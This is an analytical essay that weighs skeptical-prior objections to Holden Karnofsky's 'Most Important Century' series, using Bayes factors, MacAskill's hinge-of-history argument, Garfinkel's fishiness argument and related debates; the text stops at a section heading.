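# Objections from skeptical priors to Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series

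## What the series claims, and how precisely

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of it. In 2021, while he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, he published a series of posts called "The Most Important Century" on his blog, Cold Takes. His thesis, as stated on the series' landing page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, is that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, because advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that a deeply unfamiliar future arrives sooner than most people imagine. By August 2025, when the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) came out, Karnofsky was on the technical staff of the AI company Anthropic.

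The argument is roughly that AI systems at some point become able to do the research that people now do. Because anyone with enough hardware can copy software and run it fast, research then speeds up enormously, and inventions that might have taken thousands of years arrive within decades. One of them could be digital people, computer simulations of human minds that live and work as people do. Or the AI systems might be "misaligned", pursuing goals that nobody meant to give them. Either way, humans as they are today stop being the main force in events. Whatever replaces them might then spread across the galaxy and keep its values and institutions fixed for billions of years, which is known as lock-in. In his short introduction, *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky calls it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. He thinks it deserves attention because people alive now have a chance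 to affect the outcome.

A common objection is that the conclusion of that argument is too extraordinary for ordinary arguments to support, even if no particular step is disputed. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (17 August 2021), Karnofsky called this a very reasonable first reaction, said it had been his own, and explained why he had given it up. He was still answering the objection in March 2022, when he described several of his supporting analyses as "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof here" in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*.

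### Priors, odds and an earlier Karnofsky

The series relies mainly on two terms. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. Karnofsky has a particular kind in mind, which he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). It could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is the more precisely defined term. One reader complained that the definition of transformative AI falls far short of the standard that a forecasting researcher such as Philip Tetlock would set, and it is hard to imagine a judge ruling on whether a future was "qualitatively different".

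The objection comes from probability theory. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence under discussion. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior, written as odds, by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds.

Suppose it rains on one day in ten in some town, so the odds of rain on a given day are 1 to 9. A weather app shows a rain cloud on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. The cloud is eight times as likely on a wet day, so seeing it moves the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. Now suppose the app is equally accurate about snow, and it shows a snowflake in a town where it snows one day in a thousand. The odds of snow start at 1 to 999 and rise to 8 to 999, a probability still under 1%. The evidence is as strong as before, but snow was much less likely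 to begin with. People call a prior skeptical when it is so low that only strong evidence can overcome it. "Burden of proof" is Karnofsky's phrase for how strong the evidence has to be, given where the claim starts.

Karnofsky had made this kind of argument himself ten years earlier. In a 2011 GiveWell post, "Why we can't take expected value estimates literally", he argued that donors should combine a rough calculation of a charity's impact with a prior about how much good charities usually do, weighting each by its reliability, rather than simply fund whichever charity the calculation ranks highest. With normal distributions, each figure's weight is one over the square of its standard deviation. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 10 gives a combined figure of about 0.1. An estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of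 100 gives only about 0.01, so a larger estimate can justify a smaller combined figure if its uncertainty grows in proportion.

It is not entirely fair to use Karnofsky's 2011 post against his 2021 series. A commenter who had discussed the issue with him thought the earlier argument was meant only to stop people from settling the matter by multiplying speculative estimates, not to dismiss work on the far future. In 2021 Karnofsky kept the method but disputed how low the prior is.

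### The probabilities of 2021

In the burden-of-proof post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, in the form of something like PASTA, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He thought that if it came, there was at least a 50% chance that it would soon be followed by a world run by digital people, misaligned AI or something else, where humans as we know them were no longer the main force in events. If that happened too, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that whatever was in charge would be able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years.

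Multiplying these out gives

- transformative AI by 2100: about 67%
- and humans cease to be the main force: 67% × 50%, or about 33%
- and a stable galaxy-wide civilization becomes possible: 33% × 50%, or about 17%

Further down, Karnofsky sums up his position as a 15–30% probability that the title of the series holds in some sense, and a footnote ties that range to the last two estimates. The range therefore gives separate probabilities for two different claims, though it is easy to misread as an error bar around one probability. Each figure is rounded down slightly from a product that is itself a minimum, because the conditional odds are "at least" 50%. The difference of a couple of percentage points matters little, but it gives a fair idea of how precise the numbers are.

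### Two meanings of "most important"

Karnofsky defines the title phrase on a separate Cold Takes page, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. He distinguishes two meanings, one with higher stakes and lower odds than the other.

Under Meaning #1, this is the most important century of all time for humanity, because it contains the transition to a world in which humans are no longer the main force. Karnofsky calls such a century the most important because it would be the best opportunity humans will ever have to influence the large future that comes after them. Given PASTA this century, he puts the odds at 50/50 or better. Meaning #2 extends the claim to all intelligent life in the galaxy. It requires that whatever takes over build highly stable civilizations with locked-in values, and that enough of the locking in happen this century. Given PASTA, he puts the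 odds of this at 25% or more, and adds that he does not mean to be precise.

These figures match those in the burden-of-proof post, since half of a half is a quarter, but the wording differs slightly. The last step in that post is that the new main force "will be able to" create a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Meaning #2 requires that it actually do so, and that the decisive part happen before 2100. Karnofsky gives both claims the same probability, but the second is stronger, because a power that could fix its values for a billion years might choose not to, or might wait a few centuries.

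He also explains how this century can be the "most important" even if bigger things happen later. A talking bacterium might have claimed to live in the most important five-billion-year period, the one that would produce complex animals. Somebody in the Scientific Revolution might have claimed the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 might claim the most important decade. Karnofsky writes that they could all be right, because history has been speeding up and each shorter period sits inside a longer one. This argument protects the claim against later upheavals that fall in the same century, but not against one in the year 3000.

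The page closes with a section on the "holistic intent" of the phrase, in which Karnofsky says he chose it largely as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be. If something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now, the title will have been wrong, but he would still consider the general idea of the series "importantly right". Under a cartoon version of the series, *The Most Important Century*, a commenter asked what would follow if this turned out to be only the 17th most important century. Karnofsky's answer seems to be that not much would change. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he went further and said that even at a 0.1% chance, maybe a lot of the conclusions still follow. They may, but multiplying a tiny and very rough probability by enormous stakes is the sort of calculation he had told donors in 2011 not to take literally.

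### "Transformative" against "most important"

When Karnofsky posted the burden-of-proof piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that he had conflated the claim that transformative AI will arrive before 2100 with the claim that no other century matters as much. The commenter argued that, even if AI brings a revolution at least as big as the industrial one, the second claim depends on how many more revolutions of that size will happen before a stable galactic civilization exists. That number could change the probability that this century is the most important by a factor of ten, or a hundred if the later revolutions are bigger, but it would hardly alter what anyone should do today. The commenter wanted people to defend only the claim that AI will be "really, really big", because claims about what happens after transformative AI are easy to dismiss as speculation.

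If there were ten further revolutions as important as AI, each in its own century, this century would have a one in eleven chance of containing the most important of the eleven, even if transformative AI were certain.

A second commenter disagreed that the revolutions would be spread out like that. This commenter thought it more likely than not that revolutions as important as AI lie ahead, but also saw a good probability that AI will speed things up enough to pull a large fraction of them into the same century. The commenter compared this to the thousand years after the industrial revolution, which are likely to be the most important millennium whether or not the industrial revolution itself was more important than agriculture or AI. On this view, a period's importance depends on its share of all remaining growth and technological change. The commenter accepted that the exact probability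 of such an acceleration was debatable but saw no real way to argue for anything as low as 10%.

That answers the critic's arithmetic well, but it uses a new definition. The critic was ranking events by size, while the second commenter ranks periods by how much change they contain. Karnofsky, under Meaning #1, ranks centuries by how much influence they offer to the humans living in them. A century could easily rank first on one of these lists and nowhere near first on another, for instance if it were full of change that nobody could influence.

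Karnofsky agreed that the two claims are different and said he had tried to keep them apart, pointing to the separate probabilities. He admitted he had struggled with the title. "Extraordinarily important century" would have been safer, but he thought it failed to convey the strength of the claim. He also thought most readers start so far from his view that the stronger phrase leaves them with a more accurate picture. Because PASTA could pack many centuries' worth of events into one, he thought the odds of the title being literally true were decently high, though substantially lower than the odds of transformative AI.

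The critic had also suggested that some earlier period, such as the rise of the West, the world wars or the Cold War, might have been more important because it offered better chances to influence how transformative AI would arrive. Karnofsky pointed to a footnote on his clarifying page, where he grants that past centuries affected the future but calls their effects highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to the transition. This reply is convincing for the year 1500 but less convincing for the 1950s, when the field of AI was being founded and some of the institutions that now shape it were new.

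The critic conceded having missed some of the passages where Karnofsky separates the two claims, and apologised. The remaining disagreement was about lock-in. The critic thought it less likely this century than Karnofsky did, and had seen no especially persuasive argument for it outside specific scenarios, such as AI systems with explicitly programmed goals or the digital people of Karnofsky's earlier post. The critic thought humans might hand over to something else this century and still leave a huge amount of progress for later centuries. The critic suggested the headline "more change this century than since" some past date, to be filled in. Karnofsky found that interesting but kept his title. He accepted that they probably disagreed about lock-in, and said he didn't want his whole case to depend on it but didn't want to leave it out either.

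### The charge that no criterion exists

Spencer Becker-Kahn, who had read drafts of the series at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a harsher criticism in an essay from about 2023, arguing that Karnofsky never states what would make a century the most important. Karnofsky could have defined importance as a quantity and compared centuries by it, or named a condition that would make a century the most important if it were met. Without either, nobody can compare two centuries, and critics cannot show that this one fails to qualify. Karnofsky does not even explain the word "could" in "could be the most important century" until he gives the 15–30% estimate in a later post.

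Becker-Kahn thought this vagueness helped the series to persuade. A loose claim covers many precise ones, so a wide range of people can agree with it even if they would reject most of the precise versions. A charitable reader will also adjust the meaning of "important" to suit each argument. The essay's best example is Meaning #1, which puts the argument inside the definition by calling this the most important century "due to" the transition away from human control. Becker-Kahn compared this to saying that 4 is the most important number because it equals 2 + 2, and promising to demonstrate that it does. He thought the wake-up-call passage was worse, since it seemed to excuse Karnofsky from ever having to establish the claim in his title, which Karnofsky was still using years later.

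Several commenters defended Karnofsky. One said Karnofsky had been aiming for accessible blog posts, not a carefully reasoned philosophy paper, and would have preferred Becker-Kahn to build the strongest version of the hypothesis and then attack that. Another had always read the series as pointing at something very big that nobody can yet articulate. A third was not persuaded and noted that Karnofsky's blog presents the series as the core of his writing on AI, so people are bound to treat it as a foundation and hold it to that standard.

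Becker-Kahn opened by contrasting the looseness of the posts with Karnofsky's professed aim of examining strange possibilities "with as much rigor as possible". A commenter objected that Karnofsky was describing a mindset he had developed through his work at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and had never said that the posts were as rigorous as possible. JoshuaBlake, who had repeated the charge in the stronger form, corrected his comment. Becker-Kahn stood by the paraphrase, arguing that Karnofsky says he examines such ideas with all possible rigor and then says he has invested a lot in examining this one. That reading seems right, but it concerns Karnofsky's view of his investigation, and a thorough investigation can still be written up in a chatty blog post. The complaint about the missing criterion does not depend on this dispute.

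Becker-Kahn is mostly right about that, but Meaning #1 does contain a criterion, the best opportunity humans will have to influence the future after them. It takes up half a sentence, and Karnofsky offers no way to measure it, but someone could in principle use it to compare 2050 with 1950. He never argues from it, though. His probabilities are for events (AI arrives, humans lose their place, a stable civilization becomes possible), while his title ranks this century above all others. To get from the events to the ranking, he needs a further premise, that a century with such events in it is more important than any other. The critic who brought up later revolutions was questioning this premise.

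### Different claims, different priors

All this might be a quarrel about a headline, were it not that the skeptic's objection depends on a starting probability, and each version of the claim has its own. For transformative AI by 2100, the natural place to look is the record of AI research. One Open Philanthropy report that used little besides the amount of effort so far arrived at about 20% for human-level AI by that date. Getting from there to Karnofsky's two thirds means moving the odds from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 1, a Bayes factor of 8. For the transition away from human control, the prior depends on how long one expects to wait for an event that can happen only once. For the literal ranking, the obvious prior is one divided by the number of centuries there will ever be, which is where William MacAskill's doubts about living at the "hinge of history" come in. If civilization lasts for billions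 of years, that is less than one in ten million. JoshuaBlake worked out what it would take to get from one in ten million to one in five: a Bayes factor of 2.5 million. (Karnofsky quotes the tiny prior as the skeptic's and does not accept it.)

The versions that demand a factor of 8 and a factor of 2.5 million are connected, so the skeptic cannot simply pick one and stick to it. Karnofsky says that PASTA this century would give Meaning #2 at least a 25% chance. Someone who accepts this, and starts at 20% for AI capable enough to count as PASTA, has already given the ranking at least a 5% chance, 500,000 times the skeptic's figure, before looking at any details of AI progress. The skeptic can also reason in the other direction. If the ranking starts at one in ten million, and PASTA would make it 25% likely, then PASTA itself cannot start above four in ten million, whatever the history of AI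 research suggests. Weakening the connection, as the critic with the later revolutions proposed, does not help much, because cutting the 25% by a factor of ten raises the ceiling on PASTA only to four in a million.

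## How low the starting probability should be

The skeptic's tiny prior comes from treating every century, or every person, as equally likely to be the most important. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) sets out this reasoning in the most detail. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most important ever.

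MacAskill cared about the ranking because it affects whether people who want to do good should spend their money now or invest it for their successors to spend. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so investing may be better unless the present offers unusually good opportunities. He therefore measures how influential a time is by the expected good someone could do by spending a fixed sum then, rather than investing it. He tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

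He bases the prior on the "self-sampling assumption", under which you reason as if someone had picked you at random from everyone who ever exists. Before there is any evidence of how funny you are, for example, your chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the galaxy's stars, that chance is more like one in a million trillion.

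Strong enough evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards face up can be confident of the order, because seeing them is extremely strong evidence. MacAskill objects that nobody has evidence like that for the hinge claim. Getting from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A randomised clinical trial with a p-value of 0.05 (a result that extreme would turn up one time in twenty if the treatment did nothing) gives a factor of around 3, so it would take about fifteen independent, successful trials to reach ten million. The case for the hinge consists of informal arguments, mostly unsupported by data or well-understood mechanisms, and MacAskill finds it hard to see why they should count for much more than one good trial.

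### Karnofsky's centuries

Karnofsky applies the same argument to centuries. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and each starts with a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of being the most important. A longer future lowers that chance. Karnofsky also talks about civilization lasting for billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, which is where the skeptic's 1 in 10 million comes from.

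Karnofsky answers that we already know roughly where we are in history, which is very near the beginning. Civilization is about 10,000 years old and has already produced programmable computers and space probes. He therefore thinks it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilization to start within the next 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. Alternatively, one might give a 10% chance that it starts within the next 100 centuries. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. He grants that this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimates, so some burden of proof remains.

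The Bayes factors needed to reach his 15–30% are roughly as follows.

| Prior | Assumption behind it | Factor to reach 15% | Factor to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Civilization lasts billions of years | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | The future is as long as a 5-million-year past | 18,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky's reply | 180 | 430 |

JoshuaBlake's factor of 2.5 million, for reaching a probability of one in five, belongs in the top row. The bottom row shows that "about 100 times" is a little generous to Karnofsky, but that row presents a different kind of problem from the top row. Five or six of MacAskill's clinical trials would provide enough evidence.

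The 1 in 1,000 is also slightly too high on Karnofsky's own figures, at least by the first route, which treats the launch as practically certain to happen within 100,000 years. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he lists reasons the launch might never happen: settling other planets may be impossible, nobody may want to do it, humanity may destroy itself first, aliens may get in the way, or we may be living in a simulation. He gives these a combined chance of more than 50%, which cuts the prior to under 1 in 2,000 and raises the factor needed to at least 350 to 860. The second route, with its 10%, is unaffected.

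In that post, Karnofsky mainly defends the premise that we live early. He imagines someone who expects civilizations to rise and fall for another 100,000 years before anyone settles the galaxy. On a chart of the galaxy's history, the difference between that "conservative" view and his own is less than a pixel wide. Both views put people alive today right at the start of the galaxy's change from nearly lifeless to populated. To reject this conclusion, someone would have to be very confident that the change will never come, and Karnofsky finds such confidence equally "wild".

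Becker-Kahn thought Karnofsky was abandoning his claim about this century by saying that the important thing might happen in any of the next 1,000 centuries and that the difference doesn't matter. A commenter replied that Karnofsky was only trying to show that anyone who rejects his view for making the present too special should also reject the conservative view, which makes the present nearly as special. Both have a point. Being early raises the starting probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, but no further, because it doesn't distinguish this century from the other 999.

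### Does a special century have to be an important one?

Karnofsky also points to several "markers" that this is not an average century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the rest of history, and it cannot keep growing at its current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. Science has plausibly advanced more in the last five centuries than in all earlier ones. Programmable electronic computers are less than a century old.

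Becker-Kahn accepted that an argument of this kind could work. A may be improbable in general but probable given B, and if we know that B is true, we should use the probability of A given B. But Becker-Kahn objected that Karnofsky never makes this connection. Karnofsky mentions the growth rate, for example, but does not argue that fast growth makes a century more likely to produce transformative AI.

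To make the argument valid, Karnofsky would have to show that B is rare, and also that the most important century is much more likely than other centuries to have it. Rare features are easy to find, but most don't meet the second condition. For example, astronomers demoted Pluto in this century and presumably won't do so in any other, but nobody has any reason to expect that to happen in the most important century in particular.

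Growth is a better candidate. Suppose there will be ten million centuries and only about 80 of them can have growth like today's. If there is a 10% chance that the most important century is one of those 80, each has a 1 in 800 chance, which is 12,500 times the uniform prior. If those 80 are no more likely to include it than any other 80, the growth rate, like Pluto, gives no reason to raise the prior. So the argument depends on the 10%, and Karnofsky never defends a number like it.

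MacAskill considers rapid economic and technological progress the strongest argument against his own position. When progress is fast, civilization works through possible inventions more quickly, so it is more likely to come across the few that settle its future. He adds that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually high growth should put at least a 10% chance on it falling within the current 10,000 years. Spread over 100 centuries, that 10% is again 1 in 1,000 per century.

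Becker-Kahn is therefore right that Karnofsky's posts omit a step, but that step exists, though its use is limited. Fast growth favours this century over one a million years from now but, as MacAskill points out, not over the next few dozen centuries. Karnofsky also cannot count growth a second time to raise the probability above 1 in 1,000. The fact that computing is young could help his case more, since it distinguishes this century from the year 8000, but how much more depends on the record of AI research.

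### The case for early centuries

In a 2020 reply to MacAskill, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that our position is surprising because it is early, not because it is influential. If something like 10% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, then living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who demands incredible evidence for influence should demand almost as much for earliness, and would have to conclude that humanity has no long future or that we are living in a simulation. Once we accept that we are early, our influence is not so strange, because humanity is still on one planet, where a single disaster could wipe it out. A civilization spread over many distant stars would be much harder to destroy.

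A commenter under Shlegeris's reply put this into numbers. Suppose 10^100 people will ever live, and take the 10 billion most influential and the 100 billion earliest. Someone picked at random has a 10^-90 chance of being among the most influential and a 10^-89 chance of being among the earliest. By Bayes' theorem,

P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × 10^-90 / 10^-89 = P(early | influential) / 10.

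The number of people who come later, however large, cancels out of the calculation. If there is a 1% chance that one of the most influential people lives early, then an early person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of the most influential. The result is the same whether we include earliness in the prior or update on it afterwards as evidence. The two sides need to argue about the 1% figure.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, gave a reason to make the starting probability large in comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, an earlier version of the chapter. Lock-in and extinction can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. If the chance per century is constant, the probability that the event first happens in a given century falls exponentially for later centuries. If nobody knows the chance, the probability falls more slowly. Under Laplace's law of succession,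 the best-known model of this, the chance of the event in the next period is 1/(n+2) after n periods without it.

The prior depends heavily on when the counting starts. Counting from the beginning of civilization, 100 centuries ago, gives 1 in 102, and Karnofsky would need a Bayes factor of about 18 to 43. Counting from the first anatomically modern humans, 3,000 centuries ago, gives 1 in 3,002, and he would need a factor of about 530 to 1,290.

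MacAskill made this sensitivity one of his objections to Ord's proposal, which used a close relative of Laplace's rule. He also objected that anyone using Ord's prior would have expected the most influential people to be dead already, and that the prior treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". The sensitivity objection is good, but the comparison with "funniest" fails because extinction in the Stone Age would have prevented everything that came later, while a hilarious person living then would not have prevented anyone from being funnier.

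MacAskill agrees that earlier centuries are more likely to come before any lock-in, but his model treats this as a drawback of waiting, not as part of how influential a time is. That is sensible for deciding when to give money away. But it means his low probability does not directly apply to Karnofsky's claim, in which the century of the transition is the important one more or less by definition.

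MacAskill also argues that influence increases with time. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, and held moral views that now look appalling. That person would have done better to pass any money on to us, and perhaps we should pass ours on too. Mogensen replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that this argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as spending, but time used to win people over to impartial altruism as investing.

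Mogensen objects mainly to MacAskill's prior, because MacAskill builds a vast future into the hinge claim, while Parfit thought the present was critical partly because humanity might not survive it. If the number of people to come, N, is uncertain, the prior is the average of 1/N over the possibilities, not 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that ten million remain, counting this one. The prior for this being the most important century still to come is then just over 10%, whereas dividing 1 by the average number of centuries would give about 1 in 9 million. Using people instead of centuries, Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance of the current generation being the last raises the prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

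The correction is right, but it supports Parfit's claim more than Karnofsky's. Nearly all of the 10% comes from cases in which there are no later centuries to be more important than this one. The stronger version of Karnofsky's claim requires a civilization that lasts for billions of years, and if the future is that long, the average doesn't make his claim more likely.

### How far apart the two sides are

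In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential time at 0.1% to 1%, after allowing for earliness, life on a single planet and rapid growth. He called the range "very made-up and very unstable", but he never believed anything close to one in a million trillion. Karnofsky's prior is therefore at the bottom of the range MacAskill reached after his adjustments. Going from 1%, the top of that range, to 15–30% requires multiplying the odds by only about 17 to 42. The two men define importance differently, so the comparison is loose, but the remaining dispute is over factors in the tens or hundreds rather than the millions.

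One commenter was suspicious of how MacAskill reached that range, because his possible priors differ by ten orders of magnitude, yet after updating he is confident of the answer to within a single order of magnitude. The commenter also noted that people could have used the same argument to rule out a dangerous nuclear winter before any scientist had modelled the climate, since a real danger of that kind would make the present too influential. A prior is probably flawed if it can settle questions in climate science without any climate modelling.

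### The temporal Copernican principle

In 2024, the essayist Freddie deBoer used a simpler form of the uniform prior. He argued in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* that commentators on AI should not assume they live at a special time, just as astronomers do not assume the Earth has a special place in the universe. He supposed humanity would last 300,000 years, including 50,000 still to come, and asked how likely it was that one 100-year life would overlap with the most important period. He put that lifetime's share of the total at 0.33%, though 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%.

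That probability is 1 in 3,000. It is only three times lower than Karnofsky's own prior because deBoer assumes such a short future. He also denies that recent technology makes the present special, because he thinks the great improvements in human life came between about 1830 and 1970 and growth has declined sharply since.

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander corrected deBoer's arithmetic and then disputed his method, with an argument loosely based on one of Ord's. DeBoer's calculation works for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any year. For an event like the birth of the greatest playwright, it makes more sense to count people rather than years, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. For inventions, Alexander would count technological and economic progress. World output has tripled in deBoer's lifetime,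 which is about 20% of all growth so far if each doubling counts equally. A similar calculation with productivity, which allows for the slowdown deBoer mentions, gives about 15%.

Alexander took 15% as the prior that the most exciting advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. There have been two changes on the scale he was considering, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubled the 15% to get roughly a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

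Alexander's 30% is a reasonable answer to deBoer's skepticism about AI causing a revolution. But it doesn't address whether this century is the most important of all, because Alexander compares the present only with the past. A lifetime could easily contain a third great revolution and still come before a fourth and a fifth that matter more. Alexander admits to a similar problem with the 7% he suggests for an apocalypse, which might be millions of years and trillions of people away. The 30% is best read as a prior for something like transformative AI, and Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000 as a prior for something closer to the claim that this is the most important century.

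In the later paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI capable of speeding up research could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to make many consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. This is the kind of link that Becker-Kahn could not find in Karnofsky's markers. It is also a stronger link than economic growth, because it would single out the century in which such AI arrives.

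## Whether the believer is more likely to be mistaken

Starting from a prior of 1 in 1,000, Karnofsky needs a Bayes factor in the hundreds. Whoever judges whether his arguments supply it may judge badly, especially when the conclusion is flattering. Karnofsky raised this worry himself in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, where he imagined a reader thinking it far more likely that he had "delusions of grandeur" on behalf of the whole Earth than that anyone now alive lives at so significant a time.

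### The fishiness argument

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, took this worry apart in the comments under the post. He called it a "fishiness argument" and gave MacAskill's work on the hinge of history as an example. Very few people can live at the hinge, but people can wrongly conclude that they do in any century. So if someone comes to believe it, there is a sizeable chance that they have simply made a mistake. How large a chance depends on three probabilities:

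- e, the chance that someone makes a mistake when thinking about their place in history
- a, the chance that someone who makes no such mistake believes they live at the hinge
- b, the chance that someone who does make such a mistake believes it

Garfinkel treats a as the prior probability of living at the hinge and being able to recognise it, and b as a measure of how far bad reasoning leans towards the hinge. He gave no formula, but Bayes' theorem supplies one. A fraction (1 − e)a of people reason well and believe, and a fraction eb reason badly and believe, so the chance that a given believer's belief is sound is

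(1 − e)a / [(1 − e)a + eb].

Suppose, for illustration, that e is 0.1 and b is 0.05. Of a million thinkers across history, 100,000 make a mistake, and 5,000 of those come to believe in the hinge. If a is 1 in 1,000, then 900 of the other 900,000 also believe in it, and a believer has about a 15% chance of being one of the 900. If a is 1 in 10 million, the expected number of believers among the 900,000 is 0.09, and the chance falls to about 0.002%.

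The formula also limits how much an argument should sway someone who cannot check it. With these numbers, learning that a person believes in the hinge multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/eb, or 180. The person may have found evidence with a Bayes factor of a million, but the outsider still has to allow for the one person in 200 who believes by mistake.

Applying this directly to Karnofsky is a little unfair, because he gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century rather than believing it outright. Someone can reason well, arrive at 20%, and not live at the hinge. If the 20% is well calibrated, that happens four times out of five. The number of good reasoners who hold his view can therefore be up to five times the number who live at the hinge, which raises a from 1 in 1,000 to at most 1 in 200. At 1 in 200, the chance that he has reasoned well is about 47%, and a reader who accepts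 the other numbers should put the chance of the hinge at 47% of 20%, or about 9%. That figure should probably be lower still, because it is easier to arrive at 20% by mistake than at certainty, so b should rise too.

### Does it help that every future is wild?

Karnofsky meant his post to weaken this kind of suspicion. If the "conservative" view, with its 100,000-year wait, is also wild, then being wild is no special reason to reject his view.

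A commenter, Ardenlk, replied that the conservative view is still less wild, perhaps by enough to make someone prefer it. Garfinkel agreed. Suppose someone predicts that within thirty years humanity will have moved onto computers and begun sending out self-replicating robots, which will enclose the galaxy's stars and use their energy to run octillions of digital minds. To Garfinkel this feels much wilder than the same prediction with a start date a few hundred years away, or than humanity dying out quietly within the next million years. If wildness counts as evidence at all, a tenfold difference in wildness between two futures could matter a lot.

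He then made a more basic objection. It would be wild if long-distance space travel were impossible and ours were the only solar system ever to harbour life, but he did not see how that should change anyone's estimate of e, a or b. One possible link is that thinkers have no particular bias towards the hinge if their other options are just as strange. He rejected this because expecting the hinge in one's own lifetime is psychologically very different from expecting it in 100,000 to 200,000 years.

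Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that wildness did matter, because it changes which hypotheses are in competition. Before Karnofsky's post, there were two: either the argument for the hinge is mistaken, or we live at the hinge. Now there are three:

- the argument that we live at a wild time is mistaken
- we do live at a wild time, but the argument that we live at the hinge is mistaken
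- we live at the hinge

Christiano considered living in a wild time almost as improbable as living at the hinge. The middle hypothesis therefore looks weak, since it requires both a flawed argument and a wildly improbable time. A skeptic should instead look for a mistake in the argument that the time is wild, which he thought realistically meant denying that the stars are real or that humanity could spread to them. Doubts about when AI will arrive, or about whether anyone can influence society's path, would not help much. He suspected that people who are happy to hear that good skeptical reasoning rules out their being the most influential people ever would react differently if told that it rules out the stars.

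He admitted that this was "kind of philosophically muddled". He thought most people in the discussion already accepted something like the simulation argument. A civilization that filled the galaxy could run many simulations of its early history. If it did, most people who seem to live before the expansion would be wrong about where they are.

Garfinkel responded by separating two kinds of wildness. "Structural" wildness means that the world is intuitively strange, which seemed irrelevant to him. Quantum mechanics is also strange, and nobody thinks its strangeness makes it more likely that we live at the hinge. "Temporal" wildness means that we live at an unusually notable time, and he could see an argument for why that might matter. First, the evidence that the hinge might come within 10,000 years is obvious and robust enough that a reasonable person should assign that possibility a probability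 of at least 20%, despite a very low starting point. Second, if the hinge does come within those 100 centuries, there is roughly a 1 in 100 chance that it falls in this one. The new prior is then at least 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Karnofsky said this sounded right, that he also agreed with Christiano, and that he had meant temporal wildness all along. He conceded to Ardenlk and Garfinkel that the conservative view is, in one sense, significantly less wild than his own, and that a reasonable person could prefer it for that reason. He denied only that moving from the conservative view to his should carry an "inordinate burden of proof".

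The table below shows the results for various priors, using the same invented e and b as before. The last column gives the error rate at which a believer is as likely to be right as wrong.

| Value of a | Where it comes from | Chance the belief is sound | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Every century equally likely | 0.002% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky's reply to that prior | 15% | 1 in 51 |
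| 1 in 500 | Garfinkel's two steps | 26% | 1 in 26 |
| 1 in 100 | Certainty that the hinge comes within 10,000 years | 64% | 1 in 6 |

Temporal wildness answers the extreme form of the fishiness argument, but only by raising the value of a. Garfinkel's original objection still holds for e and b, because living early in history does not make anyone a more careful or less vain reasoner.

The bottom row also suggests that Christiano dismissed his middle hypothesis too quickly. Even someone who is certain that we live within 10,000 years of the hinge should leave a 36% chance that the argument for this particular century is wrong. If three people in ten reason badly about such things, instead of one in ten, that chance rises to 68%. Flaws in AI forecasts are common. Doubts about AI timelines concern the remaining 1 in 100, even though it looks minor next to one chance in ten million.

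### The deluded president

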